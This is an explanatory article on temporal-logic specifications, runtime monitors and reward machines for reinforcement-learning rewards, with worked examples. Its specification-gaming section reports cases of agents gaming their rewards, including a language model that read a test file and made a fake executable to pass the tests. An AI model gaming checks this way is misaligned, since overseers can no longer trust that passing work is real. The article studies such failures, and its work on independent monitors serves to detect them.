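# Temporal logic specifications and runtime monitors for rewards in reinforcement learning

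## What are rewards, traces, temporal formulas and monitors?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as that one event happens after another or that an event never happens. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977, and computer scientists adopted it to specify what concurrent programs should do. A runtime monitor is a program that checks whether a running system satisfies a statement in this logic.

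An agent learns to do whatever its reward function rewards, and a designer who writes the reward by hand, as a number for each step, can easily reward the wrong behaviour. One remedy is to write the desired behaviour as a temporal formula, compile the formula into a monitor, and then either use the monitor's output as the reward or keep the monitor separate as a check. A formula also has the advantage that people can read it. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) complain that researchers usually treat the reward function as a black box from states and actions to numbers, which gives no clue why the agent received the reward it did.

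### Rewards and returns

The usual mathematical model of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In MIT's lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the reward depends on the state and the action, while in Adalat and Belardinelli's definition it can also depend on the next state. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current step, not on earlier ones. A reward with this property is called a Markovian reward.

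A policy is the agent's rule for acting, a probability for each action in each state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards they bring in, with later rewards counting for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards of successive steps, the discounted return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and the goal of learning is a policy with the highest possible expected return. With γ = 0 only the very next reward matters. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards weigh almost as much as near ones.

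Suppose a delivery robot moves from square to square on a map, and its state is just the square it stands on. It must collect a parcel at a depot, then deliver it to a house, and never enter water. It starts at the depot, and its designer gives it a reward of 10 for the step onto the house's square (which ends the episode), −1 for each step into water and 0 for any other step. A dry route takes four steps. A wet route takes two, the first of them into a stream. With γ = 0.9, the dry route has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 and the wet route has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the best policy goes through the stream. With γ = 0.95, the dry route is better, with a return of 8.57 against 8.5, although the requirement to avoid water is the same. The designer meant to forbid entering water, but these rewards only penalize it.

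This reward has another flaw, which doesn't show up from the current starting point. A robot that started somewhere else could walk straight to the house without the parcel and still earn the 10. No Markovian reward over squares can distinguish that visit from a real delivery, because the two differ in what happened earlier. The reward needs some memory to tell them apart, which a reward machine (a finite-state machine that emits rewards) can provide.

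### Traces and labels

Temporal formulas are built from atoms, which are basic statements about one state, and do not mention squares or coordinates. The robot example needs three atoms: a for "at the depot, collecting the parcel", b for "at the house, delivering it" and w for "in water". The labelling function is the program that takes a state and returns the atoms that hold in it.

In Adalat and Belardinelli's version, the labelling function gives each atom a value between 0 and 1, and true-or-false atoms are the special case that uses only 0 and 1. One of their test problems is CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The value of their atom *balanced* is 1 when the pole is vertical and falls linearly with the tilt, reaching 0 at 0.209 radians, or about 12 degrees. The Boolean version is true up to that angle. Someone has to choose such thresholds, and the meaning of every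 formula that uses the atom depends on the choice.

A trace is the finite sequence of states or events that an agent produces in an episode, or the part of it seen so far. If we write each state as its set of labels in braces, the dry route is {a}, {}, {}, {}, {b} and the wet route is {a}, {w}, {b}.

### The formulas

Pnueli's logic describes infinite traces, which suit an operating system better than an episode that ends. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, kept the syntax and worked out what changes when the trace ends. The result is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. The positions of a trace run from 0 to *last*, and each kind of formula has a clause that defines when it is true at a position i.

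| Formula | Reading | True at position i exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| p | atom p holds now | p is among the labels at i |
| ¬φ | not φ | φ is false at i |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | φ and ψ are both true at i |
| X φ | next, φ | i < last, and φ is true at i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some j with i ≤ j ≤ last, and φ is true at every k with i ≤ k < j |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at some j with i ≤ j ≤ last |
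| G φ | always φ | φ is true at every j with i ≤ j ≤ last |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at position 0. F and G add no expressive power, because F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

The robot's task is now

F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬w

or, in words: at some point the robot collects the parcel and from that point on it eventually delivers it, and at no point is it in water. To evaluate the formula by hand, start with the innermost parts and work outwards. On the wet route:

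| | Position 0 {a} | Position 1 {w} | Position 2 {b} |
|---|---|---|---|
| F b | true | true | true |
| a ∧ F b | true | false | false |
| F(a ∧ F b) | true | false | false |
| ¬w | true | false | true |
| G ¬w | false | false | true |
| whole formula | false | false | false |

The column for position 0 alone determines whether the trace satisfies the formula. The delivery half of the formula is true there, but the water half is false because of the label at position 1, so the trace violates the formula. On the dry route, a holds at position 0 and b at position 4, so F(a ∧ F b) is true at position 0. None of the five states has the label w, so G ¬w is also true and the trace satisfies the formula. Neither result depends on the length of the route or the discount factor.

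"Eventually" includes the present, so a single state {a, b} would satisfy F(a ∧ F b) if the depot and the house shared a square. A designer who wants the delivery to come strictly later has to write F(a ∧ X F b). The trace {b}, {a} correctly fails because no delivery follows the collection. But {b}, {a}, {b} passes, because the formula doesn't forbid visiting the house before the depot. Adding ¬b U a would rule that out.

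On a finite trace, X φ is false at the last position whatever φ is, because there is no next state. On infinite traces, G F φ means that φ keeps recurring forever, and F G φ means that φ holds permanently from some point on. On finite traces, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both mean only that φ holds at the last position. For CartPole, Adalat and Belardinelli use F G *reach_goal* with the aim that the cart should always remain at its goal position, but a cart that only gets there at the last step also satisfies the formula.

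Checking a finished trace is quick, as the table suggests. Deciding whether any trace could satisfy a given formula is much harder, but it is useful when a designer has combined many requirements and two of them may conflict. De Giacomo and Vardi report that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means all known algorithms for it take exponential time in the worst case. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that the problem becomes NP-complete, which is still hard but probably easier, when traces have bounded length, as they do in episodes with a step limit.

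### One monitor, two uses

A runtime monitor reads a trace step by step and reports how it stands with respect to a specification. For the parcel formula it has little to remember: whether a has occurred, whether b has occurred at the same time or later, and whether w has ever occurred. On the wet route it can report a violation at the second state, before the robot reaches the house. (On the dry route the outcome stays open for several steps, and monitors commonly use four verdicts instead of two to cover such cases.)

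This kind of monitoring doesn't require rewards. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) presents monitors for business processes, where nothing learns from the verdicts. The trace is the record of one running process, the formulas are business rules, and the people in charge want to know about a deviation while they can still act on it.

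A reward monitor is a monitor whose output goes to the learning agent as reward. Adalat and Belardinelli describe it as a transducer, a machine that takes in a sequence of states and outputs a sequence of rewards, one for each step. Their Boolean version outputs 1 when the trace so far satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses. With a weight of 1, the dry route earns 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and the wet route earns 0, 0, 0, so the dry route now has the higher return at any discount factor above zero.

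An independent monitor may run the same code as a monitor that supplies the reward, but its verdicts don't enter the agent's reward. People use them only to check what the agent has learned. If the robot trains on the hand-written scheme of 10 and −1 with γ = 0.9, it learns to wade for a return of 8, and an independent monitor for the parcel formula reports that the trace violates the formula.

The idea of a measure hidden from the agent is older than its use with temporal logic. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gave each of its small test environments a hidden performance function that measures whether the agent complies with the intended safe behaviour. Similarly, to evaluate their reward monitors, Adalat and Belardinelli compute a task-completion score between 0 and 1 at the end of each episode and hide it from the agent. They use this score partly because totals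 from differently scaled rewards cannot be compared fairly. The score is not a temporal monitor, and it is not fully separate from the reward. For CartPole, it is the average of *balanced* and *reach_goal*, the same two atoms that feed the reward monitor, so a mistake in the labels would distort both the score and the reward.

Using a monitor to train agents and using it to check them require different evidence. An experiment in which agents learn well from a reward monitor shows that the monitor is useful for training. Most experiments with reward monitors do not test whether the same monitor would detect an agent that had learned the wrong thing from some other reward.

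### Specification gaming and the two gaps

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective without achieving what its designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples, including a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm's designers, Popov and colleagues (2017), describe it in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They gave the agent a small reward for grasping the brick, as a step towards stacking it. Their published reward counts a brick as grasped if it is at least 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that only a held brick can be that high. While designing the reward, they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent flipped the brick over to get it. According to Krakovna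 and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. They attribute the failure to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm.

Researchers who study language models now use much the same definition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and the evaluation function scores it highly. More capable systems still game their evaluations. In *SysAdmin* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini failed to compile the database program SQLite, read the test file to see what the tests checked, and made a fake executable that imitated the expected output.

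Definitions like these compare behaviour with a score and with an intention, and a formula adds a third thing to compare it with. For the delivery robot, the intention is that the customer gets the parcel and the robot comes to no harm. The formula is F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬w, together with the labelling function that gives a, b and w their meaning. The reward is the numbers the agent receives in training, whether a monitor computed them or the designer entered them by hand.

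Behaviour can therefore earn a high return and still violate the formula, as wading does under the hand-written reward. The formula can also fail to capture the intention. If the labelling function depends only on the robot's current square, a robot that keeps to the dry route, drops the parcel halfway and reaches the house without it still produces the trace {a}, {}, {}, {}, {b}.

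## How does a runtime monitor judge a trace that has not ended?

A temporal formula is true or false of a whole trace, but a runtime monitor has to report while the trace is still growing. Suppose the delivery robot's episode now continues after it reaches the house, and the robot produces the trace {}, {a}, {}, {b}, {w}. It starts on an ordinary square, collects the parcel, crosses another ordinary square, delivers the parcel, and then rolls into a pond. The simplest monitor evaluates F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬w after each step as though the episode had just ended, and reports false, false, false, true, false. Each answer is correct for a trace that stops there. But after the first three reports the robot could still satisfy the formula by making the delivery, whereas after the last one nothing it does can make the formula true. The monitor reports "false" in both cases, so its output isn't enough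 for someone deciding whether to switch the robot off.

*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most monitors in the literature do only this simple check. An anticipatory monitor also considers how the trace could continue, which lets it detect a violation as early as possible.

### Prefixes and verdicts

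A prefix of a trace is bad for a formula if every continuation violates the formula, and good if every continuation satisfies it. For the parcel formula, any prefix that contains w is bad. For F(a ∧ F b) alone, the prefix {a}, {b} is good, since no later event can undo the delivery.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart used the same idea to define LTL₃, a three-valued semantics for a system that runs forever while its observer sees only a prefix. In the restatement by Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, the verdict on a formula φ after a prefix u is

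- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- false, if every infinite continuation of u violates φ;
- "?", otherwise.

Once the monitor reaches a verdict of true or false, that verdict never changes. Amjad and colleagues treat "?" as the absence of a truth value rather than a third truth value.

On the robot's trace LTL₃ gives ?, ?, ?, ?, false, so the delivery leaves no mark at all. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart also proposed a four-valued version, which splits "?" according to whether the trace would satisfy the formula if it stopped now. For LTLf, where continuations are finite, the four verdicts are:

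| Verdict | The trace so far | Its finite continuations |
|---|---|---|
| true | satisfies the formula | all satisfy it |
| currently true | satisfies the formula | at least one violates it |
| currently false | violates the formula | at least one satisfies it |
| false | violates the formula | all violate it |

Exactly one of these applies after every step. For the robot they come out as follows, with the two halves of the formula also judged separately:

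| State | F(a ∧ F b) | G ¬w | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| {} | currently false | currently true | currently false |
| {a} | currently false | currently true | currently false |
| {} | currently false | currently true | currently false |
| {b} | true | currently true | currently true |
| {w} | true | false | false |

After the delivery, the left half of the formula is permanently true. The whole formula is only "currently true", because G ¬w covers every step up to the end of the episode and the next step could be into water. That is possible after any prefix, so a monitor for this formula can never report a final "true" while the episode is running. When the episode ends, the trace has satisfied the formula if the verdict is "currently true" and violated it if the verdict is "currently false".

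The Runtime Monitoring Language, which Donnelly and colleagues use to write rewards, has the same four verdicts. A specification in this language describes a pattern of events and can store values from earlier events. One of their examples requires an event a, then an event b that carries a number, then c if the number is above 2 and d otherwise. If the events are a, b with the number 3, and c, the verdicts after each event are currently false, currently false and currently true. The last verdict is "currently true" rather than "true" because the pattern ends after three events, so a fourth would violate it.

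In the LTLf definition, "all continuations" means all sequences of labels, including those the environment could never produce. An anticipatory monitor therefore detects a violation only once the formula and the labels alone imply it, which can be later than a person watching the robot would notice it. For example, if the robot's battery dies on a dry square before the delivery, the verdict stays at "currently false" until the episode ends, because the formula doesn't connect batteries with movement. The same happens when the robot is three squares from the house with two steps left in the episode.

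### From formula to monitor

Monitors usually compute these verdicts by turning the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which has finitely many states and exactly one next state for each pair of a current state and a possible set of atoms. A trace satisfies the formula exactly when it leaves the automaton in one of the states marked as accepting.

One way to find the automaton's states is formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. F φ becomes "either φ, as progressed through this step, or F φ again", and G φ becomes the same with "both" and "and". Applied to the parcel formula, this gives:

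1. After {}, the formula stays as it was.
2. After {a}, the left half becomes F b ∨ F(a ∧ F b). That simplifies to F b, since a robot that collects again and then delivers has delivered in any case. F b ∧ G ¬w remains.
3. After {b}, F b becomes true and only G ¬w remains.
4. After {w}, G ¬w becomes false, and so does everything joined to it by "and".

No other label produces a new formula, so the automaton has four states, one for each remaining formula. A state is accepting if the episode could stop there with the whole formula satisfied. Here, the only accepting state is the one where just G ¬w remains.

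The last step is to give each state a verdict, by checking which other states the automaton can still reach from it.

| State of the automaton | What remains | Accepting? | Still reachable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| searching | F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬w | no | an accepting state | currently false |
| carrying | F b ∧ G ¬w | no | an accepting state | currently false |
| delivered | G ¬w | yes | a rejecting state | currently true |
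| wet | false | no | only itself | false |

A state would have the verdict "true" if it were accepting and the automaton could reach only accepting states from it, but this automaton has no such state. All of this work happens before the robot moves, so during the episode the monitor only looks up the next state and its verdict. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* (2020), point out that tracking all four verdicts therefore takes no more computation than tracking satisfaction, and they let a designer attach a separate reward to each verdict.

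Combining the verdicts of small monitors for the parts of a formula can lose information. Amjad and colleagues give the example F a ∨ F ¬a. On infinite traces it is true before anything has happened, because the first state must either have the label a or lack it, but the verdict for each half is still "?". Information can also be lost when the parts contradict each other. After a first state {}, F b is currently false and G ¬b is currently true, and both verdicts could still change. But no trace can satisfy both formulas, so a monitor for the conjunction F b ∧ G ¬b reports "false" at the first step.

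### Safety, liveness and monitorability

G ¬w is a safety property because every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, so the violation happens at a definite moment, when the robot enters the water. F(a ∧ F b) is a co-safety property because every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. As Winkler and colleagues note, a safety formula never gets the verdict "currently false" and a co-safety formula never gets "currently true", which matches the two middle columns of the robot's table. The parcel formula gets both verdicts, so it belongs to neither class.

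Deciding whether an LTL formula over infinite traces is safe is PSPACE-complete, but *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) describes a shortcut that first rewrites the formula so that negations apply only to atoms. The formula is safe if the rewritten version contains no "until", which also rules out "eventually", a kind of "until". It is co-safe if the rewritten version contains no "release", the dual of "until", which also rules out "always", a kind of "release". Formulas that fail both tests may still be safe or co-safe.

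A liveness property is one that every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy. On infinite traces the delivery requirement is a liveness property as well as a co-safety property, because a robot that has wandered for a million steps may still deliver. Alpern and Schneider proved in 1985 that every property of infinite traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, and the parcel formula is already written in that form. A monitor can report a violation as soon as the robot steps into the water, but if the robot circles forever without delivering, there is no step at which the monitor could report one.

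For some formulas, a three-valued monitor returns "?" on every prefix. Two examples are G F p, "p holds infinitely often", and G(r → F a), where r stands for a request and a (in this example) for its acknowledgement. Any prefix can be followed by acknowledgements forever, which satisfies the second formula, or by requests forever with no acknowledgements, which violates it.

Monitorability is the property of a formula that makes monitoring worthwhile, and researchers have defined it in several ways. Amjad and colleagues arranged the definitions into a hierarchy and checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Three of the definitions, from the weakest to the strongest, are:

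| Kind of monitorability | Condition | A formula that meets it but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| weak | at least one prefix is good or bad | X b ∨ G F a |
| Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's | every prefix has an extension that is good or bad | F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬w |
| strong | every infinite trace has a good or bad prefix | (strongest condition) |

The formula X b ∨ G F a is true if the second state has the label b. If it doesn't, only G F a remains, and no later event can settle it. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a prefix "ugly" if it has no good or bad extension, and they count a formula as monitorable only if it has no ugly prefixes.

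All safety and co-safety properties meet that condition, and so does anything built from them with "and", "or" and "not". For "and", any prefix can be extended until it is good or bad for the left half. If it is bad, it is also bad for the whole conjunction, and if it is good, it can be extended further until the right half is settled too. The parcel formula is such a conjunction, so it is monitorable in Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's sense.

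A monitorable formula can still leave some traces without a verdict. The parcel formula is monitorable because the robot could always step into water next, which would make the prefix bad. But if the robot stays dry forever, the monitor never returns true or false, whether or not the robot delivers the parcel. Only strong monitorability would ensure a final verdict on every trace, and only properties that are both safety and co-safety, such as X b, have it.

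For finite traces, Winkler and colleagues note that every LTLf formula is monitorable with the four verdicts. But a monitor can't always reach a final verdict. The CartPole formula F G *reach_goal* depends only on the last state, so the verdict switches between currently true and currently false whenever the cart enters or leaves the goal.

Amjad and colleagues object to four-valued verdicts such as "currently true" for systems that don't stop. Their example is a light that flashes on and off forever, and the formula requires it to be on infinitely often. The verdict depends entirely on whether the light was on when the observer last looked, and they recommend keeping the infinite-trace semantics in such cases. For an episode that ends, "currently true" is the correct verdict if the episode ends at that step. Their objection applies to an agent that runs indefinitely, because a monitor that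 treats each prefix as a finished trace doesn't evaluate the infinite run that the formula is about.

### The cost of the automaton

The parcel automaton has four states, but for a formula with n symbols, the number of states can grow as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a polynomial in n. For some formulas, even the smallest possible automaton is doubly exponential in size, so a better construction algorithm wouldn't help.

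In practice, long lists of rules joined by "and" cause the trouble. Winkler and colleagues automatically extracted such rules from records of real business processes and monitored 3,637 formula-trace pairs, with a limit of 180 seconds each. The automaton method finished 2,621 (72%), and nearly all the timeouts occurred while it was still building the automaton.

Their alternative applies progression while the trace is running, so it rewrites the formula only for events that occur. After each step, it checks whether the remaining formula is satisfiable or, if the trace currently satisfies the formula, whether a continuation could still violate it. This method finished 3,535 pairs, or 97%. Running both methods in parallel and switching to the automaton once it was ready raised the total to 3,577.

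Progression can also be slow, because one step can double the length of the formula and each satisfiability check can take a long time, although the experiments rarely came near the theoretical worst case. On a separate set of formulas from a software competition, where both methods finished, progression took about twice as long on average. A reward monitor may use the same formula over many thousands of training episodes, so a slow one-time construction is probably worthwhile if it finishes at all. Progression is more useful for an independent monitor that checks a few traces against a long rulebook, and it can also report a verdict for each rule, which identifies the one the agent broke.

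Neither method works in every case when formulas can compare numbers at different steps, such as the current speed with the speed one step earlier. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) describes monitoring such formulas as undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm always returns the correct verdict.

### Checking the trace without an automaton

For many safety and co-safety formulas, a monitor can evaluate the formula directly on the trace so far, without an automaton or satisfiability checks. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is enough. The verdict is "true" if the evaluation finds that a co-safety formula is already satisfied, "false" if it finds that a safety formula is already violated, and "?" otherwise. The evaluation takes time proportional to the length of the trace multiplied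 by the length of the formula.

The shortcut fails when the states in a good prefix don't show why it is good. In F(p ∧ (F q ∨ G ¬q)), the part in the inner brackets is always true, since q either occurs later or doesn't, so the one-state trace {p} is already a good prefix. But direct evaluation has to establish one of the two alternatives. The trace contains no q and doesn't rule out a later one, so the result is "?" where an automaton would return "true". Formulas without this defect are called "intentionally" safe or co-safe, a term that Kupferman and Vardi introduced for safe formulas in 2001. The name reflects the idea that such a formula expresses what its author meant, without redundant or mistaken parts.

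Testing a formula for the defect could take more computation than building the automaton. For unrestricted LTL on infinite traces, the known method needs exponential space. Brunello and colleagues found a large class of formulas for which the test is easier or unnecessary, those of the form F ψ or G ψ, where ψ refers only to the present and the past. On infinite traces, polynomial space is enough to test them. On finite traces, every formula of this form passes, so no test is needed.

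Restricting formulas to the past does not reduce expressive power, because every safety or co-safety property that LTLf can express has an equivalent formula in one of these two forms. However, Artale and colleagues showed in 2023 that some LTLf formulas become exponentially longer when rewritten to refer only to the past.

The parcel formula is neither safe nor co-safe, so it doesn't qualify as a whole, but its two halves do. G ¬w already has the right form. The delivery half can be written as F(b ∧ O a), where O ("once") means now or at some earlier step. This means that at some point the robot is delivering and has collected the parcel by then. The monitor can then evaluate each half directly instead of using the automaton. It can combine the results here because the halves share no atoms, so neither can make the other impossible. If G ¬w is violated, the whole formula is false. If the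 robot has stayed dry, the whole formula is currently false before the delivery and currently true after it.

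## Why does a reward need memory, and how does a formula supply it?

The delivery robot's hand-written reward is 10 for stepping onto the house's square, whether or not the robot has the parcel. Adding a reward for reaching the depot wouldn't fix this. A Markovian reward is the same for the fifth visit to the depot as for the first, so the robot could collect it repeatedly by stepping off the depot and back on. The usual fix is to add "carrying the parcel" to the state by hand, but with a temporal formula, a program can work out what to add.

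### What a Markovian reward cannot express

To find out which tasks a Markovian reward can express, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, first had to say what a task is. They used three definitions:

- A set of acceptable policies. The reward has to make every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse.
- An ordering of policies, which may leave some of them unranked. The expected returns have to follow the ordering.
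- An ordering of traces of a fixed length. The return of each trace has to follow the ordering.

For each definition they proved that some task, in some environment, has no Markovian reward that expresses it.

One of their counterexamples needs only two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. The agent should use each action in exactly one of the states. If we name a policy by its action in the left state followed by its action in the right state, then 12 and 21 are acceptable and 11 and 22 are not. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the agent alternates between the two states whatever it does. Its return is then a sum of two parts: L₁ or L₂, for what it collects in the left state with action 1 or 2, and R₁ or R₂ for the right state. Two of the requirements are

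- 12 beats 11: L₁ + R₂ > L₁ + R₁, so R₂ > R₁
- 21 beats 22: L₂ + R₁ > L₂ + R₂, so R₁ > R₂

and no numbers satisfy both. Whether action 1 is right in one state depends on what the agent does in the other, and a Markovian reward has no access to that. One bit of memory is enough to solve the problem, because the reward could then pay 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one.

Abel and colleagues also mention a more natural task, "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markovian reward makes those four better than all others.

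Such cases aren't rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, a Markovian reward could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for finite environments that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs the environment's transition probabilities. They prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

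Rewards with memory can express more than Markovian rewards, but not everything that a temporal formula can. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies that each can produce. Reward machines can produce every ranking that Markovian rewards can. In LTL, a policy's score is the probability that its infinite trace satisfies the formula. Reward machines and LTL can each produce rankings that the other can't.

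LTL is limited because a formula is only true or false. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single trace and scores 0 or 1, so no formula can rank three such policies as best, middle and worst. Reward machines have a different limitation, which is that a small change in the policy can change the discounted return only by a small amount. Suppose a robot stands beside the house and steps in with probability ε at each moment. If ε is above zero, the robot eventually enters with probability 1, so it fully satisfies F b. At ε = 0, that probability drops to 0. A discounted return can't reproduce this jump because, as ε approaches 0 and the expected wait grows, the return shrinks smoothly to its value at ε = 0.

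This difference matters less for episodes with a step limit, where the probability of entering in time also shrinks smoothly with ε. Subramani and colleagues consider only infinite traces and policies that choose each action from the current state of the environment alone. They say that many, but not all, of their results carry over to policies that use the history. They also suspect that the most expressive of the 17 formalisms are too hard to optimise in general.

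### From the formula to a larger state

A non-Markovian reward depends on the whole history of states and actions rather than only the last step. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove introduced decision processes with such rewards in 1996. They specified the reward as a list of temporal formulas about the past, each with a number attached. At every step, the agent earns the sum of the numbers for the formulas that its trace so far satisfies. *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove's method of solving these processes kept track of the state history and produced far too many states.

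In 2018, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi instead wrote the formulas in LTLf, or in its extension LDLf, which adds regular expressions, and turned each formula into a deterministic automaton. The automaton's current state then contains everything about the past that can still affect the reward. For the parcel formula, the state is searching, carrying, delivered or wet.

The next step is to combine the environment with the automaton in a product process. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state s and an automaton state q. If δ is the automaton's transition function and L the labelling function, the product moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under an action with probability

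- P(s′ | s, action), if q′ = δ(q, L(s′));
- 0, otherwise.

The agent earns the formula's reward whenever q′ is accepting. That condition depends only on the current step in the product, so the reward is Markovian again.

Suppose the robot works in a dry corridor of three squares, with the depot at one end, the house at the other and an empty square in the middle. Each move takes it to a neighbouring square. It starts in the middle without the parcel, earns 1 for the delivery, which ends the episode, and has γ = 0.9. The middle square appears in the product twice, once for each memory state the robot can have there:

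| State in the product | Return if it first moves to the depot | Return if it first moves to the house |
|---|---|---|
| (middle, searching) | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| (middle, carrying) | 0.81 | 1 |

The returns assume that the robot makes the best moves afterwards. From the same square, it should go to the depot if it hasn't collected the parcel and to the house if it has. A policy that depends only on the square has to treat both cases alike, and it never completes a delivery if it always goes the same way from the middle. The best it can do there is choose either direction with equal probability, which gives an expected return of about 0.57 instead of 0.81.

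On the product, the robot doesn't need any further memory. The product is an ordinary Markov decision process, and every such process with discounted rewards has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The equivalence result of Brafman and his co-authors, as De Giacomo and colleagues restate it, connects this to the original problem. Every policy on the product has a counterpart in the original process that uses the history and earns the same rewards, and the reverse also holds. So the best memoryless policy on the product is as good as the best policy that takes the entire history into account. (If the episode has a step limit, the best move can also depend on how many steps remain, and the state then has to include a step counter.)

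An agent can learn on the product without anyone building it first. The training program runs the automaton alongside the environment and gives the agent both states at each step, and a standard algorithm such as Q-learning learns a policy from these pairs and the rewards. If the program passes on the reward but not the automaton's state, the agent can again choose only one action, or one fixed set of probabilities over actions, for each square.

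If a formula stays satisfied, the agent earns the reward again at every later step. Camacho and colleagues give the example of a care robot that earns 100 if its patient takes medicine, but not before lunch. They note that the designer must change the formula to reward only the first occurrence. The parcel robot avoids this problem only because its episode ends at the house.

The product can also become large when there are several formulas, because it includes one automaton for each and their numbers of states multiply. De Giacomo and colleagues instead merge the automata into a single machine that outputs the total reward, and then minimise it. In their most favourable example, each formula i, from 1 to n, gives a reward of 1 if atom i is the only true atom at step i. The separate automata add a number of states that grows at least as fast as n factorial. The merged machine only has to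 count steps, so its size grows in proportion to n. However, it no longer records which formula produced the reward, so a designer who needs that information needs separate monitors.

### Reward machines

Designers can also write the finite-state machine themselves and skip the formula. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the reward machine for this purpose. They define it as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where

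- U is a finite set of machine states and u₀ is the initial one;
- δᵤ takes a machine state and the set of atoms that are now true, and returns the next machine state;
- δᵣ takes the machine states before and after the step, and returns a reward function over the environment's states and actions.

In a "simple" reward machine, δᵣ returns a fixed number instead of a function. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version with a set of terminal states that end the episode. In this version, the reward function that δᵣ returns depends only on the machine state before the step. If the machine is simple, the number depends on that state and the atoms that are now true.

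A simple reward machine for the parcel task, with two terminal states, looks like this:

| Machine state | Atoms now true | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| searching | w | wet (terminal) | 0 |
| searching | a | carrying | 0 |
| searching | anything else | searching | 0 |
| carrying | w | wet (terminal) | 0 |
| carrying | b | delivered (terminal) | 1 |
| carrying | anything else | carrying | 0 |

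It has the same form as their running example, in which a robot must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations.

Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that there is little reason to hide the reward function from the agent, since somebody had to program it. An agent with access to the reward machine can work out what a step would have earned if the machine had been in a different state, and learn from that too.

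Their algorithm, Q-learning for Reward Machines, keeps a separate table of estimates q_u(s, action) for each machine state u. Each entry estimates the return from taking the action in environment state s while the machine is in state u. When the agent moves from s to s′, the algorithm goes through every machine state u, not only the current one, and does the following:

1. It finds the machine state u′ that would follow u, given the atoms true in s′.
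2. It finds the reward r that the machine would have output.
3. It moves q_u(s, action) part of the way towards r + γ max q_u′(s′, ·), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Suppose the corridor robot has just started, all its estimates are 0, and it moves from the middle to the house without the parcel. In the state "searching", the step earns nothing and the estimate stays at 0. The same step would have earned 1 if the machine had been in "carrying". If each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, the estimate for moving to the house while carrying rises from 0 to 0.5, even though the robot has never collected a parcel.

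This is valid because the robot's next square depends on its current square and its move, not on the machine state. If the parcel were heavy enough to slow the robot, the load would have to be part of the environment's state, and the robot couldn't use steps it took without a parcel to learn how to move with one.

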